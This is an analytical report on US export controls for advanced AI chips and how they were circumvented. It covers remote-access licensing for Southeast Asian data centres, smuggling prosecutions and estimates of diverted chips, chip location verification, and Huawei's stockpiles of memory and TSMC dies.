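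The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already renting "significant" computing power to covered companies. An application still pending on 17 February would not be enough. BIS approved 21 applications in the 116 days after it published its H200 rule. At that rate, it would approve about 16 in 90 days. The number of affected data centres is not public. For applications under the remote-access rule, officials must examine an operator's customers as well as its chips.

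An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which could stop it from buying more chips or replacing broken ones. It is less clear whether continuing to rent out its existing chips would be illegal, because BIS did not say which prohibition these licences would lift, according to WilmerHale. The rule could reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies by mid-February, but only if operators end their contracts, or if BIS refuses licences and enforces the deadline.

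### The first weeks

The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's republished version of the story named Dell and Supermicro among the companies that had told buyers their orders would not ship. Three people familiar with the matter said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and none of the companies confirmed the halt. Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*, but CNA's sources saw little sign that he would resist the new rules.

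Lenders also reacted before any licence decision was due. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance. Some banks financing the project stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance was considering leaving the deal. Dechert explains that a licence problem can delay a project, reduce its income and lower the value of its collateral. For a Malaysian data centre, much of the collateral is the chips. If the operator defaults, the bank now needs a licence to sell them to another Malaysian company too.

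Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Southeast Asia Amid US Export Crackdown*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, mentions offers of thousands of B300s shortly after the announcement but does not identify the sellers. These reports suggest that some operators did not expect to receive licences, or did not think their tenants would wait for approval.

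Others did not know how to apply. An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times during the 90-day period that there was "no guidance on execution". BIS does not appear to have published any guidance by early December. The BIS press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale regards this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government, which could slow licensing if the officials handling applications did not choose the policy.

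China's commerce ministry said it would "take countermeasures" but did not specify any, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. The week before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

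### Why a supplier may stop more than it has to

Much of the reported halt may simply be compliance with the rule. From 19 November, Dell needed a licence to send advanced servers to any company in Malaysia without an American parent, so it had to hold those orders until BIS approved them. The halt went further than the rule required if it also covered American-owned data centres or servers already in transit, and CNA mentions no exception to the halt for either.

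A supplier has good financial reasons to stop these shipments too. Under the 2018 export control act, a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Suppose that finding another buyer for a server costs the supplier 2 per cent of the server's price. If it ships the server and BIS imposes the maximum penalty, it loses 200 per cent. On average, refusing the order is cheaper whenever the chance of such a penalty is above:

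2 ÷ 200 = 1 per cent

A supplier can't easily be 99 per cent sure who owns its customer's customers, especially if a tenant uses several subsidiaries or rents through an intermediary. It could also lose its right to export, which would cost a company like Supermicro far more than losing one order. Nvidia had another reason to be cautious because the US government was investigating one of its cloud customers, Megaspeed, over alleged smuggling.

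If the supplier has no other buyer, refusing the order would cost it the whole profit on the sale, so it would have more reason to collect the documents, apply for a licence and wait. The size of Nvidia's backlog therefore affects how strictly the company applies the rule.

### Whether the servers can go elsewhere

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the rule would not affect the company's total revenue because of the backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin. Jefferies' estimate amounts to 10 to 14 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the October quarter's rate. Both can be true if Jefferies counted only lost sales to affected customers, not what Nvidia could sell to others instead.

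Nvidia's own forecasts provide a rough test. Its revenue in the two quarters to October amounts to about $425 billion a year. Growth of 75 per cent, which is what Nvidia thought it could supply in fiscal 2028, would bring this to about $744 billion. Customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, or $850 billion. If the rule removes $62 billion of that demand, the remainder is:

850 − 62 = $788 billion

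This is still $44 billion more than Nvidia expects to be able to supply, so Kress's claim is plausible. But the claim depends on customers' forecasts being fairly accurate. If the remaining customers asked for just 6 per cent more than they will buy, as buyers sometimes do in a shortage, the excess demand would disappear.

Another buyer could have a standard server running in about five weeks, but only in a building with spare power and cooling. Southeast Asia has such buildings, including some built for Chinese tenants. American cloud companies could rent this space and install chips there without the new destination licence. Some of the servers might then go to the same countries as before, with American companies as the customers.

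Operators can switch chips already installed in the region to new users even faster. They can end a Chinese company's contract and give a Japanese company access to the same machines without a delivery or an export licence. The technical work might take only days, although finding a new customer and settling the old contract could take much longer. This is the quickest way to redirect computing power in a data centre, and BIS previously had no rule aimed at it.

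### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

BIS describes its new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", but states in the rule's introduction that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It now interprets the phrase "for an entity" to include chips sent to a data centre where a covered company is the only or main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the licence requirement to report themselves.

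The old and new tests can give different results. If a data centre has 500 H100s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company, the company uses 60 per cent of the capacity and so meets BIS's test under the 2023 rule, but the 300 chips have a combined TPP of 4.7 million, well below the new limit. If another data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, the company uses only 10 per cent of the capacity, too little to meet the old test, but the 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which exceeds the new limit.

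Lawyers dispute BIS's claim about 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. National Law Review treats the interpretation as retroactive and likely to surprise many companies. BIS's best argument is the wording, since a data centre that buys chips mainly to serve one Chinese company could reasonably be said to buy them "for" that company. But BIS had published advice that computing services were not covered, and the 2023 rule did not mention a 50 per cent test. A company that relied on that advice could argue it had no fair notice.

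BIS has a stronger case for the new licence requirement on chip exports than for regulating a change of tenants at a data centre. The 2018 act lets it control goods according to their end use, which includes who will use a chip remotely. WilmerHale questions whether the act also lets BIS regulate a foreign company's computing service when a data centre changes tenants, since the company sends no goods to the user.

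A court may not settle the question of BIS's authority before February. The act exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review, and a company that sues would risk its relationship with BIS, which decides its licence applications. Many operators will probably comply even if they doubt that BIS has the authority.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of this doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's authority to cover remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. BIS had supported the bill. WilmerHale points out that this support implied BIS needed a change in the law, which makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already had the power.

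The House of Representatives has passed the bill, and it is waiting for a vote in the Senate, according to Head Topics. WilmerHale confirmed in mid-November that the bill had not become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, 45 days after the rule took effect. If the Senate has not passed the bill by then, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. BIS would then still be relying on the 2018 act when the deadline for existing data centres arrives six weeks later.

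## Smuggled chips: how long detection and prosecution take

Once a smuggler has taken an accelerator into China, US officials have no practical way to recover it or turn it off. Enforcement can therefore reduce the supply only by preventing further shipments. In six American criminal cases from 2025 and 2026, the first arrest, charge or guilty plea came 11 to 45 months after the earliest shipment or order that prosecutors have dated. An investigation of the Singaporean company Megaspeed has lasted about two years or more without any announced charges.

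### Megaspeed

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia accelerators, enough for about 40,000 at the $50,000 each assumed earlier. In October 2025 the New York Times alleged that Megaspeed had made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

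Before November 2026, only re-exporting the chips clearly required a licence, so investigators have to establish where the chips went as well as who used them.

The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement in mid-November 2026. BIS noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Seventeen months later, the authorities had still not disclosed any charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company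 Megaspeed in 2024*.

BIS thus took between 4 and 17 months to request the sales records, depending on when in 2024 it opened the case. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within two months of that request, but deliveries to the wider group may have continued. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, the government allowed deliveries to a company it was investigating.

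BIS could have acted without waiting for a prosecution. An "is informed" letter can take effect on the day a supplier receives it, as Nvidia's did in 2022. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Officials may have wanted to collect evidence before alerting the company, but waiting also gives a smuggler time to move more chips.

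### Six criminal cases

Only one of the six cases is known to have produced guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The claims below about the other five cases are allegations.

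The largest case concerns three people linked to an American server maker, which FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) identifies as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

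Two other cases involve small companies in California. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments by ALX Solutions to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* dates his alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024.

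Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in connection with the export of 400 A100s through a company called Janford Realtor, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The sixth case concerns an order placed in October 2023 in the name of a company in Thailand, according to the government's account, quoted in *Donald Trump Understands Real Power* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall.

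| Case | Earliest dated shipment or order | Arrest, charge or plea | Approximate months between | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 | Tens of millions of dollars | Justice Department |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 | 1 October 2026 | 33–45 | More than $300 million | CBS News |
| Order for a company in Thailand | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 | More than $20 million in part-payment | Townhall |
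| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | 19 November 2025 | 13 | 400 A100s | Justice Department |
| Hao Global | October 2024 | 10 October 2025 | 12 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Justice Department |
| Server maker's associates | Late April 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 11 | At least $510 million in about three weeks | Justice Department |

The cases that began before 2024 took at least 29 months and the later ones about a year, but this may not mean that enforcement has become faster, because the table includes only schemes that prosecutors have already found. If a scheme began in October 2024 and took as long to prosecute as ALX Solutions, it would not become public until August 2027. The table's start date for the largest case is also too late, because the buyer began ordering servers in 2024.

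Someone often had reason for suspicion long before the arrest. In the Thai case, the supplier noticed in January 2024, about 26 months before the charges, that nobody from the Thai company was on an email about the compliance review, and called this "odd". In the Earthmade case, one of Lui's associates allegedly told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

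Investigators can also stop shipments before they arrest anyone. In Florida they prevented two further exports, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. In some cases, therefore, the time from first shipment to arrest overstates how long a smuggler can operate freely.

Punishment takes longer still. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026, 16 months after his first shipments. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

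### How many chips reached China

The prosecutions give a minimum. Lui's company ordered the 27 servers, which contained H100s, for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. With eight accelerators to a server, that is about $35,000 per H100. At this price, the amounts in the Earthmade, Hao Global and server-maker cases add up to:

($300 million + $160 million + $510 million) ÷ $35,000 ≈ 28,000 H100s

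The true number of chips could be lower, because newer servers cost more and Hsu did not complete every export. The 400 A100s in the Florida case add little, since they have the arithmetic performance of only about 126 H100s.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, used trade statistics to look for chips that prosecutors had not found. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sends a server to Malaysia and someone resells it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import of Taiwanese origin. They found that China's reported server imports from Taiwan were worth 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

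This gap can include legal trade as well as smuggling, because the customs category covers ordinary servers, which companies can legally send through a third country. The ratio is also very sensitive to Taiwan's small direct exports. If those fell by half and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise to about 150.

Nanos and colleagues therefore divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units. They got an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They estimate that at least about $11 billion of this trade in 2026 was in AI servers.

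High prices are good evidence that the shipments contained accelerators, but weaker evidence of how many of the servers had them. Suppose customs officers count a rack of 72 accelerators worth $3.6 million as one unit, and it arrives with nine ordinary servers worth $20,000 each. The average value per unit is $378,000, although nine of the ten units contain no accelerators. Some expensive servers are also legal in China, including those with licensed H200s or Nvidia's RTX Pro cards.

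Other errors would make the estimate too low. Hsu's group falsely described its chips on shipping documents, and goods declared as something else may not appear in the server category. A server assembled in Malaysia might also count as Malaysian rather than Taiwanese.

SemiAnalysis has also published a larger figure, based on its own data, of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell chip about 2 kilowatts, including their share of the server, networking and cooling. On those assumptions, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and 1.07 million chips. The number would be higher if SemiAnalysis counted only the power of the chips themselves.

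The trade statistics account for only part of this. At $50,000 each, $11 billion buys 220,000 accelerators, which would use about 0.44 gigawatts if all were Blackwells. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000, or about 0.2 gigawatts of H100s. The SemiAnalysis figure is nearly eight times as high, but it appears to be a cumulative total rather than an annual one. Three years at the central estimate for 2024 would give about 0.6 gigawatts, so the two estimates are compatible only if smuggling grew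 quickly after 2024 or if the 2024 amount was near the top of the report's range.

Both estimates are much larger than the 28,000 chips in the priced prosecutions. Even if smugglers moved only 140,000 chips, those cases would cover about a fifth of them.

### Limits on BIS investigations

Until November 2026, sellers did not need a licence to send accelerators to most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS therefore had no application to examine, and often could not check a buyer until after the servers had arrived. The new licence requirement lets BIS check buyers before shipment, which could matter more than faster prosecutions.

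BIS has few resources for checking where chips go after export. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in three weeks in 2025 were worth more than two and a half times that amount. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, there were 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

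Checks abroad depend on the host government's cooperation, and inspectors may not recognise what they find. In the server-maker case, the defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and later used some of the replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. The real servers had gone to China by the time of the audit. Prosecutors brought charges seven months after the audit.

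A bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill could shorten delays between suspicion and investigation like the one in the Thai case, but it would also give BIS more reports to assess.

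Smugglers can also register a new company in days, whereas BIS has to identify the company and gather evidence before adding it to the Entity List. Once it is listed, they can start again under another name. ALX Solutions' owners founded it shortly after the United States began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly smuggled.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to make its lists harder to avoid by issuing the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, a foreign company automatically comes under the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 per cent of it. BIS adds the owners' shares together, so two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent are enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. BIS would no longer have to find and name each subsidiary.

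The rule was in force for 42 days. It took effect on 29 September 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), and BIS suspended it from 10 November after trade negotiations with China. In return, Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

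The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. The day before, BIS published an extension of the suspension through 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again. By then the rule will have applied for about 9 per cent of the time since it first took effect.

Even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force, it would have done little about the cases described here. It excludes American companies, so it would not have covered ALX Solutions, Earthmade, Hao Global or Janford Realtor. It also applies only to companies with a listed party as an owner, which a new company may not have. For accelerators, the 2023 controls already cover foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule would add more for other goods and for companies that several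 listed parties own jointly.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

If exporters could check where a chip was after delivery, they might notice a diversion within days. One method is to send the chip a message over the internet and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

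5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

Kuala Lumpur is within that distance and mainland China is not. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. A slow reply proves less than a fast one, because network congestion can delay the reply even when the chip is in the right place.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software and would offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features for this purpose than earlier generations. Most of the chips named in the prosecutions are older A100s, H100s and H200s. A location requirement would therefore be easier to apply to new exports than to older chips like those already smuggled.

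The industry has disagreed about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia had privately told him it could do the checks. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This makes Foster's account more credible, at least for chips that can run the software.

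The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way to detect diversion. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the version a House committee approved 42–0 in March did not mandate location tracking and let the Commerce Department waive some requirements.

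Under that version, the department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The alleged use of replica servers supports her point, because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

The March text gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026 with that deadline unchanged, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. The requirement would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not automatically cover chips already installed abroad.

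In the server-maker case, regular location checks could have raised an alarm in May 2025 instead of August. The buyer's alleged purchases averaged about $104 million a month over two years. If they were spread evenly, stopping sales three months earlier would have kept about $310 million of servers from the buyer. Location checks would have done less to shorten the seven months between the audit and the charges, because prosecutors still had to establish who was responsible.

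BIS would also need people to follow up the alarms. Chips stop replying when they break, when an operator disconnects them, or when someone takes them to China. If exporters monitored a million chips abroad and 1 per cent failed to reply in a given week, investigators would have 10,000 chips to account for.

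## Stockpiles built before a control: memory and chip dies for Huawei

A buyer can avoid the need to smuggle by stocking up before a control takes effect. In 2024 Chinese companies imported an estimated 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it. Huawei also acquired about 2.9 million processor dies that TSMC had made for another company, Sophgo, although US rules already forbade this. Each stock was enough for more than a million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The memory control became binding 29 days after BIS issued it, but at the rate Huawei was building accelerators, its foreign memory would have lasted another 17 to 19 months.

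### Why imports rise first

A company that expects to lose access to a part can buy more than it currently needs and store the rest. Deliveries therefore rise between the first rumours of a control and the date it takes effect. How long the stock protects the company depends on how fast it uses the part:

months of cover = stock ÷ monthly use

A company that has 600,000 memory stacks and uses 50,000 a month has enough for 12 months. If it still gets 10,000 a month from smugglers or domestic suppliers, it draws only 40,000 from the stock, which then lasts 15 months. It can also make the stock last longer by cutting production, but then the control is already reducing its output.

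Stockpiling memory costs Huawei far less than losing chip sales for lack of it. The company's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM, which would cost $1,920 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes for smuggled memory. At 10 per cent interest, holding that memory for a year would cost $192. A 910C board sold for about 90,000 yuan, or roughly $13,400, at the start of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The holding cost is about 1.4 per cent of the revenue Huawei could lose on each board without the memory.

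The main risk of stockpiling is that the parts go out of date. Asia Times reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies mostly wanted HBM2E, which was already two generations behind the most advanced memory. But HBM2E suited the accelerators they were making, so they could expect to use it.

### Thirteen million memory stacks

Chinese companies had months of warning before the US restricted HBM sales to China. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year. One of their sources said that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. A day later, TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung's HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024) said that the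 restrictions might come as early as late August, which was three months before they did.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days before compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chinese companies begin buying more HBM | About a year |
| 6 August | Reuters reports the stockpiling | 147 |
| 27 November | Fortune reports that the coming rule includes HBM | 34 |
| 2 December | BIS issues the rule, in force the same day | 29 |
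| 31 December | Exporters must comply with the HBM controls | 0 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. Companies had to comply with some other parts of the rule from 2 December, so the bureau could have set the same date for HBM.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million memory stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the control's announcement and its compliance date. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had memory to spare because it had largely failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's Chinese customers then passed the stacks on to Huawei. Huawei was on the Entity List, so that transfer may have broken US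 rules even when the original sale did not.

TSMC was using about 10 million HBM chips a quarter in 2025. If Jun He meant complete stacks, the 7 million that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 were about twice what TSMC later needed in an average month. HBM takes more than two quarters to produce, so Samsung must have started these stacks by about June 2024, before the press reported the stockpiling. This is possible if Samsung had a large unsold stock, or had begun production in response to the Chinese orders of early 2024. But Patel and colleagues describe the rush as lasting a whole quarter, so some of the 7 million may have left Samsung before 2 December.

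Epoch AI uses the same total of 13 million stacks in its own model, so its work doesn't independently confirm the figure.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

US rules had prevented TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 it emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian research company, had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and suspended shipments to it the same month (Claims Journal, 2025). Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

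BIS then sent TSMC an "is informed" letter. Reuters reported on 9 November that the letter required TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers certain AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes from 11 November. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, according to Verdict.

By the time TSMC stopped, Huawei had most or all of the dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. The researcher Lennart Heim estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, which appears to be a reposted article. A letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, mentions only "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024.

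The 2.9 million dies were a large supply for Huawei but used little of TSMC's capacity. Epoch AI gives the die's area as about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 whole dies fit on a wafer. If every die worked, TSMC needed about 36,000 wafers, equal to about 11 days of production at a factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month. An order of that size, spread over a year or two, would not have looked unusual.

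Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The maximum civil penalty under the 2018 act is twice the value of the wafers, or about $1 billion. For comparison, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, according to Claims Journal.

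### Who has to prove what a chip is for

The Sophgo case showed how much the 2023 rules relied on what customers told a foundry. BIS had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold.

A dishonest designer had other ways to mislead a foundry. It could order a die just under the transistor limit and hire another company to package it into a controlled accelerator. Its contract might forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and even engineers who have the file can struggle to work out how fast the finished chip will be.

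The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore based its foundry rule of January 2025 on two things that are easier to check. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can ask the packaging company how many transistors the finished product has. The rule took effect on 16 January, and companies had to comply by 31 January. It presumes that a logic chip is a controlled accelerator if the chip is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

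Suppose an unknown designer in Singapore orders a 7-nanometre die with 40 billion transistors and says it is for a car. Under the 2023 rules, the order would not have triggered the transistor warning, and the foundry could have accepted the designer's description unless it had another reason to be suspicious. Under the 2025 rule, the foundry needs a licence to ship the die anywhere in the world, whatever the designer says it is for, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or an approved packaging company can vouch for the product.

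Most of the burden of this falls on honest designers. Start-ups without approved status may have to wait even if their chips have nothing to do with AI. It also means that a false statement alone is not enough for a company like Sophgo to get its dies.

BIS weakened the rule, perhaps unintentionally, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The worldwide licence requirement for foundries is in the same paragraph of the regulations, so it was unclear whether foundries still had to comply. In his letter, which Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026, Moolenaar asked BIS to clarify this but said that foundries had generally continued to follow the rule. BIS tightened the presumption in November 2026. TSMC then reportedly held back some shipments while it checked its customers (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

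### How many accelerators the two stocks could support

Huawei needs both dies and memory, so the smaller stock limits how many accelerators it can make. Most of the stored stacks hold 16 gigabytes. A 910B has 64 gigabytes and therefore four stacks, while a 910C has 128 gigabytes and eight. Both need four stacks for each die, so the comparison doesn't depend on which of the two Huawei makes:

2,900,000 × 4 = 11,600,000 stacks

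Huawei would need 89 per cent of the 13 million memory stacks in China to use all of its TSMC dies. Other Chinese companies also make accelerators, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. On that assumption, Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of dies. If it had received all the stacks, it would have run out of dies first.

Some accelerators also fail in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent work, which reduces the output from both stocks equally.

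| Assumption | 910Cs from TSMC's dies | 910Cs from foreign HBM | Input that runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei gets all the HBM, no packaging losses | 1,450,000 | 1,625,000 | Dies |
| Huawei gets 80 per cent of the HBM, no packaging losses | 1,450,000 | 1,300,000 | HBM |
| Huawei gets 80 per cent of the HBM, 80 per cent of packages work | 1,160,000 | 1,040,000 | HBM |

The difference is only about 10 per cent, smaller than the likely error in the estimates. Replacement supplies matter more. Huawei can get more dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers were still not producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up TSMC's dies by about June 2026 and SMIC to have enough capacity to replace them. If so, memory would be the limit whichever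 stock ran out first.

To find out when the memory would run out, we need to know how quickly Huawei used it. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would make 805,000 accelerators in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If the other 152,000 were 910Bs, and a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei used this many stacks a month:

(653,000 × 8 + 152,000 × 4) ÷ 0.8 ÷ 12 = 607,500

Epoch AI subtracts the memory that Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 from its original 10.4 million stacks. By its figures, 2.8 million remained at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 910Cs. The months of cover are:

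2,800,000 ÷ 607,500 = 4.6

At that rate, the stock would have run out around mid-May 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of its stock in 2025, which saved enough for another 150,000 910Cs. That would make the stock last two and a half months longer, until early August.

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that foreign HBM would run out by the end of that year, which fits a faster rate of use. They thought SMIC's output in 2025 would be enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. To finish them all, Huawei would have needed about a million stacks a month, which would have emptied a stock of 10.4 million in ten months. It made far fewer chips, and Patel and colleagues blame the shortage of memory. If they are right, the control was already reducing Huawei's output in 2025, because Huawei was rationing memory it could not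 replace while it still had millions of stacks in storage.

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

Nobody outside Huawei has published a count of the remaining stock. Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei's production will use it up during 2026, but other evidence is needed to confirm this.

In September 2026, Reuters' sources said that a Huawei Ascend 910C board cost more than 110,000 yuan, up by at least 22 per cent since January. Huawei had raised the quoted price of its newer Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and the sources blamed the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Standard, which republished the report, added that Chinese companies had relied increasingly on grey-market memory since December 2024, typically paying several times what buyers elsewhere paid.

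In November, The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays the report without having verified it, and quotes a broker in Shenzhen who said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

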